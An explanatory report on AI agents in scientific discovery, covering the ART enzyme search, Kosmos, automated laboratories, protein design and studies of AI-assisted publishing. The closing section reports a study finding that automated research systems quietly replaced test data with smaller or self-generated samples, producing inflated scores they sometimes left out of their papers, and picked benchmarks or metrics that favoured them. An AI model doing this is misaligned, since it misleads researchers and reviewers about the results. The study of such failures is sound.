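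Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search, which lasted 21.5 hours and took 949 agent sessions:

1. The scientists gave Claude one brief, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.
2. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and a second reviewed it. Agents could open new tasks as they went.
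3. The agents gathered about 200,000 clusters of reverse transcriptases and scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes.
4. They wrote 19 reports on the most interesting candidates for people to read.

ART came from a detour in an agent's analysis. While reading the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme, the agent noted that one stretch kept recurring at regular intervals. Before writing its report, it worked out how many copies there were, compared the arrangement with known systems and searched for earlier papers on it.

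This detour is the case's strongest evidence that a language model can find something non-obvious. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in the company's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, that ordinary software sorts sequences by features people chose in advance, so it misses any oddity that nobody thought to list. Human experts notice oddities but can't read billions of sequences. The agents ran on Claude Mythos 5, a general model, and the team traced the behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA.

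A specialised model contributed to a similar find a year earlier. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes how Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR gene editing, and his group looked for proteins that share a structural feature with the CRISPR enzyme Cas9. The search returned so many distant relatives that the researchers used a language model trained on protein sequences to sort them into families. One family, TIGR-Tas, had regularly spaced repeats beside its genes. The model did the sorting, while people designed the search, noticed what was interesting and worked out what the system did. In Anthropic's search, a general model also chose which paths to follow.

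### What the laboratory confirmed

The three parts of ART occur together, and this correlation is well supported. The arrays contain between 3 and 21 copies of a repeat, and random DNA would not produce such a regular row beside the same two genes in different phages.

Anthropic's scientists, who did all of the laboratory work themselves, then found that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. Constantin reports that in data other researchers had already published on a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, up to 8% of the phage's RNA came from the array 15 minutes after infection. An array that produces so much of a phage's RNA probably benefits the phage.

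Yoon and colleagues suggest that the RNAs direct the enzyme, as guide RNAs direct the enzymes in CRISPR. This causal claim is still a hypothesis, because the team has not shown that the enzyme is active or works on these RNAs. Nobody knows what the system does for the phage. Constantin reports Anthropic's argument that only a handful of known systems combine these features, and that all of them cut, copy or paste DNA. This makes a similar role for ART worth testing, although a handful of cases is weak evidence for a general rule.

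Some biologists objected to the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, describes a widely shared post by the biologist Lucas Harrington, who wrote that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The history of CRISPR supports him. Researchers described the first CRISPR repeats in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belong to a bacterial immune system until 2007. Still, someone had to notice the repeats first, and they were useful to later researchers long before anyone could explain them.

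The hit rate is also unclear from this result, because the agents filed 19 reports and Anthropic's announcement concerns one system. The method is remarkably good if most of the other 18 reports describe real and unfamiliar systems. But if they describe known systems or database errors, people did an important part of the work by choosing which report to pursue.

Accounts of the human contribution differ slightly. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026), the announcement limits the scientists' part to the initial prompt and the laboratory work, but the technical report describes a search without human intervention, followed by a second phase in which the authors directed the analysis while Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system was found "mostly, though not entirely, by Claude". Recul's *Claude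 found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) cites Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who noted that four of the report's six authors are senior molecular biologists. They chose to search for reverse transcriptases, a family that had already produced useful tools.

### The Copenhagen claim

Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same thing. Bot Mutiny relays his account from the New York Times. Mestre came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, and his team nicknamed them "jumbotrons". He said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year but had not published its findings. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the newspaper that many people in the field knew of these systems.

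Mestre's team had also used Claude regularly to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared unpublished results with it. He kept drafts of his dissertation on a private Claude account. He worried that this material had helped to train later models. But Recul reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't prove that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

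Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the ART system. It said that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The company had acknowledged from the start that earlier studies had identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude was apparently the first to notice the array and the partner gene.

Whether Mestre's group saw the repeats first is a separate question from whether Claude learned of them from his conversations. The group may well have seen them first, and dated drafts or analysis files could establish whether it did. The second question is harder to settle from outside because it depends on Anthropic's training records. The session transcripts support the company's side, since they show an agent coming upon the repeats while reading DNA and then checking them, but they can't rule out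 that something in the agent's training made it look there.

If Mestre is right about the date and Anthropic is right about the training data, the episode amounts to an accidental hidden-result test. The agents would have used raw sequences to reach a finding that specialists had already made and kept to themselves. Anthropic could no longer say that nobody had noticed the pattern, but the case that a general model can find such patterns would be stronger, because a second group had confirmed that this one was real.

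### Cells written as sentences

*Scaling Large Language Models for Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* (Rizvi, Levine and colleagues, 2025) describes C2S-Scale, a family of models from Google and Yale University that works from measurements of single cells. To build the largest version, the team took Gemma 2, a general-purpose language model from Google with 27 billion parameters, and trained it further on data from more than 50 million cells.

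A language model reads text, so the team had to represent each cell as text. Laboratories can count the RNA molecules that each gene in a cell has produced, which gives a list of thousands of numbers. The software lists the genes' names from most to least active, forming a "cell sentence". This omits the exact counts, but researchers can approximately reconstruct them from the ranking.

The model can then read a cell sentence together with ordinary words, such as the tissue the cell came from, the patient's disease or the name of a drug. Researchers can ask it what type of cell a sentence describes, or have it predict the sentence for the same cell after treatment. They can use these predictions to screen thousands of drugs virtually before testing any in the lab.

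The researchers were interested in tumours that the immune system overlooks. Cells display fragments of their proteins on their surface (antigen presentation), and immune cells inspect the fragments for signs of cancer. Signalling proteins called interferons make cells display more fragments, but many tumours contain too little interferon for this to have much effect. The team wanted a drug that would amplify a weak interferon signal but have no effect in the absence of interferon.

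The virtual screen covered more than 4,000 drugs in two settings. One used patient samples in which tumour and immune cells were interacting and some interferon was present. The other used isolated cancer cells without that immune context. The software looked for drugs with a large difference between the two:

conditional effect = predicted effect with immune signals − predicted effect without them

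Google reported that between 10% and 30% of the leading candidates already had some support in the literature, which is evidence that the predictions were not arbitrary. The others were unexpected, including silmitasertib, a drug that blocks the enzyme CK2. The model predicted that silmitasertib would strongly increase antigen presentation in the first setting and barely affect it in the second.

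The team tested this in human neuroendocrine cells, a cell type absent from the training data. Silmitasertib alone did not change antigen presentation, and a low dose of interferon alone raised it modestly. Together they raised it by roughly 50%.

This result is better evidence than a drug effect alone would be, because the model had predicted both the effect and the condition for it. A drug that stressed the cells generally would probably have acted without interferon too. Scientists already knew that CK2 influences the immune system, so the target was not entirely surprising, but Google said nobody had reported that silmitasertib increases antigen presentation.

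The evidence has the same gap as the drug tests on leukaemia and liver scarring. Google's announcement gives a laboratory result for one drug, so it doesn't show how often the model's unexpected candidates succeed, or whether a simpler statistical method would have ranked silmitasertib as highly. More antigen on the surface of cells in a dish also doesn't show that immune cells would destroy a tumour in a patient.

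People decided to look for a conditional amplifier and designed the two settings that revealed it, and the model then identified the drug. C2S-Scale joins data and language, but gene activity was its only kind of measurement, to which the text added labels and background knowledge. It did not combine gene activity with, for example, microscope images and patients' records.

### Joining data with reading

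Kosmos comes closer to that. Edison Scientific, a company that grew out of FutureHouse, released it in November 2025, and Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Kosmos: An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery*. It uses general language models, which write code for standard statistical tools in the same way that a human analyst would. A run works as follows:

1. A scientist supplies a dataset and a broad objective.
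2. Several agents start work at the same time. Some analyse the data and others read papers.
3. Each agent's findings go into a shared record, which the developers call a world model. It keeps track of what the system has found and which questions remain open.
4. The system uses this record to set the next round of tasks, so a result from the data can prompt a search for papers, and a paper can prompt a new analysis.
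5. After up to 20 rounds, or about 12 hours, the system writes reports in which every statement links to a piece of code or a paper.

An average run reads about 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. The shared record is important because a language model can't process that much material at once, and earlier agents tended to lose track of what they were doing.

Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate, but accuracy varied widely with the kind of statement.

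| Kind of statement | Statements checked | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation combining the two | 19 | 57.9% |

The last row matters most because a new hypothesis is an interpretation of this kind. That row covers only 19 statements, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 36% and 77%. If errors were independent, a hypothesis that needed one statement of each kind would have all three right only 41% of the time (0.855 × 0.821 × 0.579). The links to code and papers help readers find errors, but they help less with interpretations, because the sources may all be sound and the inference from them still wrong.

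Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings from Kosmos. Three match results that human researchers had already reached but that Kosmos did not access during its run. In one of these, Kosmos identified humidity during heating as the main influence on the efficiency of a type of solar cell, based on manufacturing records. The team considers the other four findings new.

One of the four findings concerns SOD2, a protein that protects cells from damage by reactive forms of oxygen. Kosmos combined studies of how genetic variants affect the level of SOD2 in people's blood with studies of how variants affect what heart scans show. It concluded that higher levels of the protein may reduce scarring of the heart muscle.

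The method, called Mendelian randomisation, is a partial answer to confounding. People inherit their genetic variants more or less at random, and neither smoking nor heart disease can change them later. If a variant that raises the protein also goes with less scarring, the protein may be the reason. The estimate is a simple ratio:

effect of protein on scarring = effect of variant on scarring / effect of variant on protein

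For example, with invented figures, if a variant raises the protein by 0.5 standard deviations and lowers the measure of scarring by 0.05, the estimated effect is −0.1 standard deviations of scarring per standard deviation of protein. The estimate is wrong if the variant also affects the heart by some other route, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment that raises SOD2 and measures the result, though stronger than an ordinary correlation.

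Human researchers invented this method and use it routinely, and they had collected all the data. Kosmos chose the protein, found the connection between the relevant datasets and ran the calculation. General models may contribute most to such work in this way, because there are far more possible pairings of proteins, variants and scans than any team has time to consider. But testing so many pairings also produces more false discoveries. Edison itself warned that Kosmos often pursues results that are statistically significant but scientifically irrelevant, and recommended running it several times on one objective. Repeated runs explore more possibilities, but they also increase the number of tests, and agreement between runs on the same data can't replace testing the result on a new sample.

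Little is known about whether combining several kinds of data improves a model's hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues have not tested Co-Scientist on multimodal datasets, and most questions in BioMysteryBench can be answered from one kind of data. More material can even make explanations worse, as happened in a study of oncology letters when the number of letters rose from 80 to 160.

A direct test of whether an agent uses the connections between kinds of data would be to give it the same patients several times, first with only their genetic data, then with blood proteins added, and then with scans. Each time, the agent would commit to a fixed number of predictions about patients at another hospital. If the predictions improved with each addition, the agent would be using those connections. If they did not, it might be analysing each kind of data separately and then writing an explanation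 that links them.

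## Whether discovery has become faster

Kosmos finishes a run in about 12 hours, but a fast run speeds up discovery only if the experiments and checks that follow can keep pace. Some researchers have timed an automated system on a single project, and others have compared the published output of scientists who use AI with that of scientists who don't. Good evidence shows that some steps now take less time, but the evidence about how long it takes to make a discovery is much weaker.

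### A laboratory that runs the whole cycle

King followed his yeast robot Adam with a second robot, Eve, which he designed for drug discovery. His group at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden has now connected Eve to language models and put it to work on yeast. Brunnsåker, Gower and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, describe the result, which the university announced in September 2026. It is a closed-loop laboratory, where software chooses experiments, machines run them, and the results guide the next choice:

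1. The software starts with about 60,000 facts about yeast from public databases, written as logical statements. It searches them for patterns that several mutant strains share, such as poor resistance to lithium.
2. A statistical model links these patterns to the levels of amino acids that other researchers had measured in 4,678 strains, each lacking one gene. This produced 1,933 hypotheses, one of which was that yeast with little arginine in its cells resists lithium poorly.
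3. For each amino acid it investigates, the software picks the hypothesis with the strongest link. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes several plans for testing it, and a second agent chooses one. A person checks that the plan is safe, and a third agent converts it into instructions for the robots.
4. The robots grow yeast for 20 hours with and without the stress and the added nutrient. They then measure the chemicals inside the cells.
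5. The software tests whether the nutrient changes the effect of the stress. It stores every result, including failures, and can use the data to form a new hypothesis.

The language model, GPT-4o, designed the experiments, but the hypotheses came from logical rules and statistics. The model also suggested mechanisms, which the team made little use of. Brunnsåker and colleagues say that ordinary rule-based programs could have replaced the model in some steps, but that these would have taken time and expertise to develop.

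The team evaluated nine hypotheses. One predicted that arginine would make yeast more sensitive to caffeine. Caffeine alone cut growth by 53%, and each millimolar of arginine alone cut it by 2.5%. When the yeast received both, each millimolar of arginine cut growth by a further 19%, so the combination was more harmful than expected from their separate effects.

Three of the nine predictions about resistance were correct, three were wrong about the direction of the effect, and three had inconclusive results. Among the six clear results, the system predicted the direction no better than chance, but six results are too few to judge it by. Each hypothesis also predicted that the added nutrient would build up inside the cells, but only the caffeine hypothesis was right about both the build-up and the resistance. Some of the wrong predictions still led to new findings, such as evidence that the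 amino acid lysine protects yeast against high concentrations of sugar.

The system also completed a full discovery cycle. After an experiment with formic acid contradicted the original hypothesis, the software looked for chemicals in the cells that were associated with better growth in the acid. It chose aminoadipate, the highest-ranked one the laboratory had in stock. In the next experiment, aminoadipate partly protected the yeast from formic acid, as predicted, although each substance was highly toxic on its own. In another case, the stored results made a new experiment unnecessary because an earlier run had already tested the combination and did not support the hypothesis.

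Brunnsåker and colleagues report the 20 hours of growth but not the total time for a cycle, and they don't compare the system's speed with human scientists'. People still prepared solutions, moved some plates by hand and carried files between computers that weren't networked. In the university's announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries*, Wik (2026) quotes King as saying that such systems "have the potential to reduce the time" that complex questions take.

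The team downloaded its yeast facts in December 2024 and submitted the paper in January 2026, which suggests that the whole project took at least a year. Much of that time presumably went into building the system, and later projects would not have to repeat that work. The journal then took four months to accept the paper, enough time for about 150 of the 20-hour growth runs done one after another.

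### Designing proteins in two days

A language model has more clearly shortened one step in protein design. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (August 2026) describes a campaign to design minibinders, small proteins that bind tightly to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work this way. Each design is a narrow hypothesis that the protein will bind to its target.

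Claude designed the proteins with specialised programs that protein engineers already use, which propose shapes and sequences and predict how two proteins fit together. Claude chose where on each target the proteins should bind, combined the programs, and selected 30 designs per target in each set-up. The scientists wrote a very long opening prompt, then only approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 bound to their targets, and Claude succeeded against 14 of 15 targets.

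| Set-up | Time for design | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one session per target | 24 hours for each target | 35.1% |
| Typical campaign, by Anthropic's estimate | Days to weeks | 10–15% |

The hit rates are more informative than the count of 14 targets. If every design had an independent 10% chance of binding, the chance that at least one of 30 would bind is 96% (1 − 0.9^30). In practice, success depends heavily on the target, and none of Claude's 90 designs for one large bacterial protein was confirmed to bind.

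Anthropic calculated the typical rate from a public collection of earlier designs that others had made for different targets, often with older tools. The campaign also had a lot of computing power. The third set-up could use up to 2,500 hours of graphics-processor time per target, compared with roughly 960 for the other two, which may explain some of its lead. A fairer test would give human experts, or a simple script, the same programs, targets and computing time.

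A recent competition provides a closer comparison for one target. Mythos Preview had a 40% hit rate on that target, compared with 3.7% for the competitors' designs, and its top-ranked design bound more tightly than the winning design. This is strong evidence that Claude can do this design work well, though the competitors may have had less computing power.

Testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks. If design and testing each took three weeks, cutting design to two days would make that step more than ten times as fast, but it would shorten the whole project only from 42 days to 23, making it 1.8 times as fast. The higher hit rate saves more money than time, because laboratories test many designs at once. The project in this example also ends with a binder, which is only the first step towards a drug.

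### A cheaper recipe

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) claims that the bottleneck in much of the life sciences is iteration, the cycle of trying something and adjusting it. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks automated this cycle for a method that makes proteins without living cells. The method combines the DNA that encodes the protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria (the lysate), salts, sugars and other chemicals.

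In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a laboratory in which GPT-5 proposed mixtures for making a standard fluorescent protein. Software rejected any that the equipment could not make, and robots in Boston tested the rest and returned the results. Over six rounds in six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures. The best one made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the baseline of $698, which the team calculated from a recipe that Olsen and colleagues had published in 2025. The yield rose by 27%.

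It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. After the third round, Ginkgo's scientists improved the DNA and the lysate. For the fourth, they gave the model internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data and the Olsen paper. Performance then jumped, and any of these changes could have contributed.

Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the Olsen recipe, and the robots' standard protocol used less of both. By the paper's figures, using less of them accounts for more than 80% of the saving per litre of mixture. GPT-5 still had to find mixtures that produced more protein with less of these ingredients, but the better lysate may also have helped with that. Testing the Olsen recipe with Ginkgo's new DNA and lysate would show how much.

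Before it received the Olsen paper, GPT-5 recommended several ingredients that were important to that paper's recipe, including ribose and cheaper building blocks for RNA. Smith and colleagues believe they could not have run so many experiments so quickly without an autonomous laboratory driven by a language model. But researchers had already used machine learning to optimise such mixtures, and the study does not compare GPT-5 with an older program choosing the same number of experiments.

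### Improvement without explanation

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of automated laboratories, separates improving a property from deciding between hypotheses, because the two require different choices of experiment. To lower the cost of a known product, a system can keep testing variations of whatever has worked best, even if those tests can't tell rival explanations apart.

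GPT-5 identified, for example, that mixtures containing the compound spermidine tended to yield more protein. In the last round their median yield was 0.253 grams per litre, compared with 0.131 for those without it. Mixtures with and without spermidine could also differ in other ingredients, so this is only a correlation. GPT-5's proposed explanation was that spermidine stabilises DNA and RNA. Smith and colleagues call the model's explanations plausible but say they need experimental validation.

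The Chalmers laboratory came closer to testing explanations. It checked whether the added nutrient had entered the cells, and it gave other yeast a different amino acid for comparison. These checks exposed weaknesses in most of its hypotheses. A system that looked only for faster growth could have ignored those weaknesses.

Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, conclude that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance. Cost per gram is an ideal criterion, which helps to explain why automated laboratories can show clear progress on problems measured this way. They may not make the same progress in finding explanations. For example, a laboratory could have spent years improving acid-reducing drugs without learning that a bacterium causes ulcers.

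### Jams, spills and queues

Laboratory robots can work all night, but someone has to be on call in case they stop. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, which makes and tests new materials. Its robots can't always recover on their own if a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out. The system then alerts a sleeping graduate student, who looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem from bed.

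Sisson reports that the A-Lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. That speed alone doesn't show how much faster the lab produces knowledge. In 2023 its scientists reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the paper was later corrected.

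Xu and colleagues therefore recommend counting attempted experiments, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately. In a hypothetical laboratory, robots can attempt 100 experiments in the time a person takes to do one, but they are idle 40% of the time and a fifth of their runs produce unusable data. They therefore produce 48 valid results in that time. If people can check only five of those results in the same period, the laboratory confirms at most five.

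Ginkgo's laboratory had milder problems. Only two of the 480 plates of mixtures GPT-5 designed had serious flaws. In one, an error in converting units meant that every well contained only two sugars. Early on, repeated tests of the same mixture often gave very different yields. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes, and Ginkgo's staff tested and changed the stock solutions by hand until the typical variation fell to 17%. When the laboratory was busy with other work, some reactions meant to last 20 hours ran for up to 30.

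### Months of work in a day

Companies often compare an agent's running time with an estimate of how long people would have needed. *Building the agent-driven era of science with NVIDIA BioNeMo Agent Toolkit*, from Lila, a company that runs automated laboratories, describes agents doing in minutes or hours what would have taken a team weeks or months. The writer offers this as a personal observation, not a measurement. Such comparisons depend on who estimated the human time, what they included in it, and whether the comparison counts the time people spent checking the agent's work.

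In a chemistry example that Anthropic published alongside the protein designs, Claude Opus 5 received raw files from two routine measurements of a compound. One, NMR, helps confirm a molecule's structure, and the other, LC-MS, measures its purity. Claude worked on both at once and finished in 23 and 19 minutes, with results that closely matched those of the laboratory that had made the measurements. Anthropic gives several figures for how long the work takes a person, and the estimated speedup depends on which one is used.

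| Human time used for comparison | Claude's time | Claude's apparent speed |
|---|---|---|
| Four days from the first measurement to the finished report | About 25 minutes | 230 times as fast |
| Two hours from loading the LC-MS sample to the report on it | 19 minutes | 6 times as fast |
| Half an hour to an hour of analysis for a typical sample | About 25 minutes | 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast |
| Two minutes of hands-on processing for the NMR data | 23 minutes | One-eleventh as fast |

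None of these comparisons is exact. The four days include time when the sample was waiting its turn, and the two minutes may not cover everything that Claude did. Claude can also save a chemist time while being slower, because the chemist can do something else while it works. For a scientist, the useful measure is

time saved = time to do the work by hand − time spent instructing, checking and correcting the agent

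Checking the results can take up most of the time that work with a language model requires. Scientists who collaborated with the developers of Kosmos estimated that a single half-day run did about six months of their own work. Taken at face value, that is a speed-up of about 365 times. If checking the report then took three weeks, the speed-up would be about eight times. That would still be impressive, but it depends on the scientists' estimate, and people are poor at judging how long a task they never did would have taken. The scientists may also have counted analyses that they would have known to skip.

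Researchers could measure the effect on speed more reliably by randomly assigning similar projects to teams with and without a language model agent, then timing each project until an independent group confirmed a result. They would also have to count the projects that never produced a confirmed result.

### Scientists who use AI publish more

Studies of the published record don't rely on anyone's estimate of time saved. The largest is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), by Hao, Xu and colleagues, including James Evans of the Chicago study of hypotheses. *Nature* published it in 2026. It analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. A language model trained to recognise AI methods from titles and abstracts identified 310,957 papers that used them.

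Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI also began leading research projects 1.37 years earlier.

Most of this evidence concerns older forms of AI. A typical AI paper in Hao and colleagues' data might use a neural network to classify images of cells. They divide the period into eras of traditional machine learning (up to 2014), deep learning (2015 to 2022) and generative AI (from 2023), and describe their results for the last era as preliminary. Like Evans's later study of 39 million papers, their analysis misses scientists who use a chatbot without saying so in the title or abstract.

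The comparison also has a selection effect. Scientists who write more papers have more chances to write one that uses AI, so AI users would have written more papers on average even if AI had no effect on output. For example, if half of all scientists wrote 3 papers, half wrote 30, and every paper had a 1% chance of using AI, scientists with at least one AI paper would have written 27 papers on average, and the others 15. Well-funded laboratories may also be more likely to adopt AI and to publish a lot. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage persisted among scientists with similar early careers, which removes part of this problem, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

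In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied language models specifically, using 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect the use of language models, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite older abstracts and measured how its word choices differed from the originals. They treated an author as an adopter from the first paper whose abstract resembled the rewritten ones, and compared adopters with similar authors who had no such paper.

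After researchers adopted language models, their output rose by 36.2% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), 52.9% on bioRxiv (biology) and 59.8% on SSRN (mainly social sciences). The team left out papers in core AI fields so that the rapid growth of AI research wouldn't inflate the figures.

Selection could again explain much of the rise. Authors can be flagged only when they post a paper, so they are more likely to be flagged in a productive period. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes simulations and placebo tests of this design that showed similar rises even when language models had no effect on output. The percentages are therefore not reliable measures of the models' benefit, though the models may still have one. Kusumegi and colleagues say that their study does not establish causation.

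Differences between groups of authors are some evidence that the effect is real. The rise was largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the server, compared with 24% to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. This difference is consistent with language models mainly helping people write in English, but it could also appear if the first group's output was already growing faster. Help with writing shortens the last stage of a project and has little to do with finding better hypotheses.

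### What the extra papers contain

More papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries, and even the number of papers can be ambiguous. *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research* (2026) notes that "AI is producing more papers" can mean at least four different things. For instance, an archive may list the same paper under several subjects, so it has more entries than papers.

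Kusumegi and colleagues tried to measure quality by checking which preprints had been published in a journal or at a conference by June 2024. Among papers with no sign of a language model, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to have been published, but among papers that showed signs of one, those with more complex writing were less likely to have been. The team found the same reversal in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine learning conference. Polished prose therefore no longer helps editors identify good work, and many well-written but weak papers could slow everyone down. But the result doesn't show that papers written with language models are worse on average, and many of the newest preprints had little time to be published before the cutoff.

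The evidence on whether AI narrows research is mixed. Hao and colleagues found that batches of AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than batches of other papers, probably because AI papers cluster where data are plentiful. This doesn't establish the contraction of science that the team describes, because AI papers make up only 0.75% of the total and would shrink a field only if they displaced other work. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who adopted language models cited a wider range of sources, including more books and slightly newer papers.

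Random assignment would avoid the selection problem. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026) reports a trial in which researchers who received AI-written criticism of their manuscripts made substantive revisions and became more likely to use AI tools later. This is good evidence that AI feedback changes papers, but the trial did not measure the speed of discovery.

AlphaFold is not a language model, but it offers a rare chance to see what happens when one slow step in research becomes almost instant. Laboratories had previously spent a great deal of time and money working out protein structures by experiment. In July 2021, hundreds of thousands of AlphaFold's predicted structures became available to all researchers at once, so its effects are easier to separate from differences between scientists who adopt AI and those who don't.

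*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compared proteins that had no known structure before the release with those that did. Basic research on the proteins without a known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to the others, so in this case AI drew attention to neglected subjects. But scientists determined structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, apparently because they used the predictions to support their experiments, not to replace them. Hill and Stein also found no sign so far that early-stage drug development had turned to the newly accessible proteins.

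## What people still have to do

AlphaFold automated one step in the study of a protein and left the rest to biologists. Systems built on language models automate more steps, and descriptions of what remains for people can seem to conflict. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)* credits Robin with every hypothesis, analysis and figure in the main text of its paper. The paper's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), calls the approach only "semi-autonomous". Both descriptions are fair because people did the laboratory work. Anthropic says that Claude found the ART enzymes with only high-level direction from its scientists, but also describes a way of working in which agents and people collaborate at every step.

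Xu and colleagues assess the whole system, including what people decided and did, because a platform's label can hide who set the goal, dealt with ambiguous results or confirmed the finding.

### Who did what

The table divides the work in this way for four of the projects.

| Project | Chose the question | Filtered the hypotheses | Ran the experiments | Interpreted the results | Checked novelty |
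|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist (leukaemia and liver) | Scientists | Ranking agent, then scientists | Scientists | Scientists | Reflection agent and scientists |
| Robin | Researchers named the disease, and Robin chose the mechanism | A language model | Researchers | Robin's agent Finch, with human analysts repeating some of the work | Researchers |
| Enzyme search | Anthropic's scientists | Agents, then scientists | Anthropic's scientists | Claude and the scientists | Agents and scientists |
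| Chalmers laboratory | Researchers set the limits, and software chose within them | Software, with a person checking safety | Robots, with some manual help | Statistical software, then researchers | Researchers |

The table lists what people did, which may be more than they had to do. None of the four teams reported repeating its project without one of the human steps, so the evidence that a step was necessary is indirect. That evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

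The evidence that people still need to interpret results is fairly strong. Finch's estimate of ripasudil's effect was more than four times the human analysts' estimate, and scientists accepted only 58% of the statements in which Kosmos combined data with literature. People outside the project also need to check claims of novelty. The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* reports that Robin's paper prompted discussion of earlier work proposing ROCK blockers for macular degeneration. In the enzyme search, the competing claim came from a group that had not published, so a literature search could not have found it.

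There is less evidence that people are needed to filter hypotheses. Hand-picked ideas got better ratings in the first Stanford trial, but no laboratory project has compared the experts' choices with what the system would have chosen. The Chalmers robots show that people are needed to run experiments mainly where a laboratory lacks the right machines.

### The AI Scientist

Research done entirely on a computer needs no one to handle samples, so people can be less involved. The AI Scientist, from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, does machine learning research from start to finish. The first version, from 2024, proposed an idea, adapted a human-written code template, ran the experiments, plotted the results, wrote a paper and then reviewed it. The second version, from 2025, works without templates. It explores a branching tree of experiments and develops the most promising ones.

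Some of the resulting papers have passed peer review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) notes that workshops at ICLR, a major AI conference, accepted work from The AI Scientist and from a system called Carl. ACL, a leading conference on language processing, accepted a paper from another system, Zochi, for its main programme. The degree of human involvement varied. Carl and Zochi need an expert's approval before the experiments, before the writing and after the paper is finished.

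Acceptance is weak evidence that the research was sound, because reviewers mainly judge the finished paper and seldom see how the work was done. Luo and colleagues examined how two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, did their research.

### Four hidden pitfalls

Luo and colleagues invented a task that could not have been in the systems' training data and used it to look for four faults. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether the row is acceptable. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place. The systems had to develop a method for classifying the rows and report how well it worked.

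Researchers can make a method look good by testing it on easy benchmark datasets. The team offered each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under random names, listed the best previous score on each, and asked it to choose four. In 82.4% of the 945 runs where Agent Laboratory made a choice, it took the first four on the list, whatever the order. When The AI Scientist could not see the previous scores, it chose fairly evenly across the five difficulty levels, with 18% of its choices at the easiest. When it could see them, that share rose to 47%. Neither system chose its datasets for how well they would test the method, though this isn't quite cherry-picking, since a high previous score is also harder to beat.

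The team tested for leakage of the test answers by randomly reversing the labels on 20% or 30% of the test examples. A method that had not seen the answers should then score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist reported at least 97% in four of its 20 runs, including three perfect scores. It had replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it generated itself, rather than looking at the answers, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two of 20 runs and disclosed neither.

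The team also supplied two equally suitable scoring rules and altered the data so that one gave a better result than the other. Neither system consistently chose the rule that gave the better result. The order of the instructions influenced Agent Laboratory. In all 20 runs where the instructions listed one particular score first, it reported only that score. The AI Scientist used neither score in 16 of its 40 runs and reported other measures instead.

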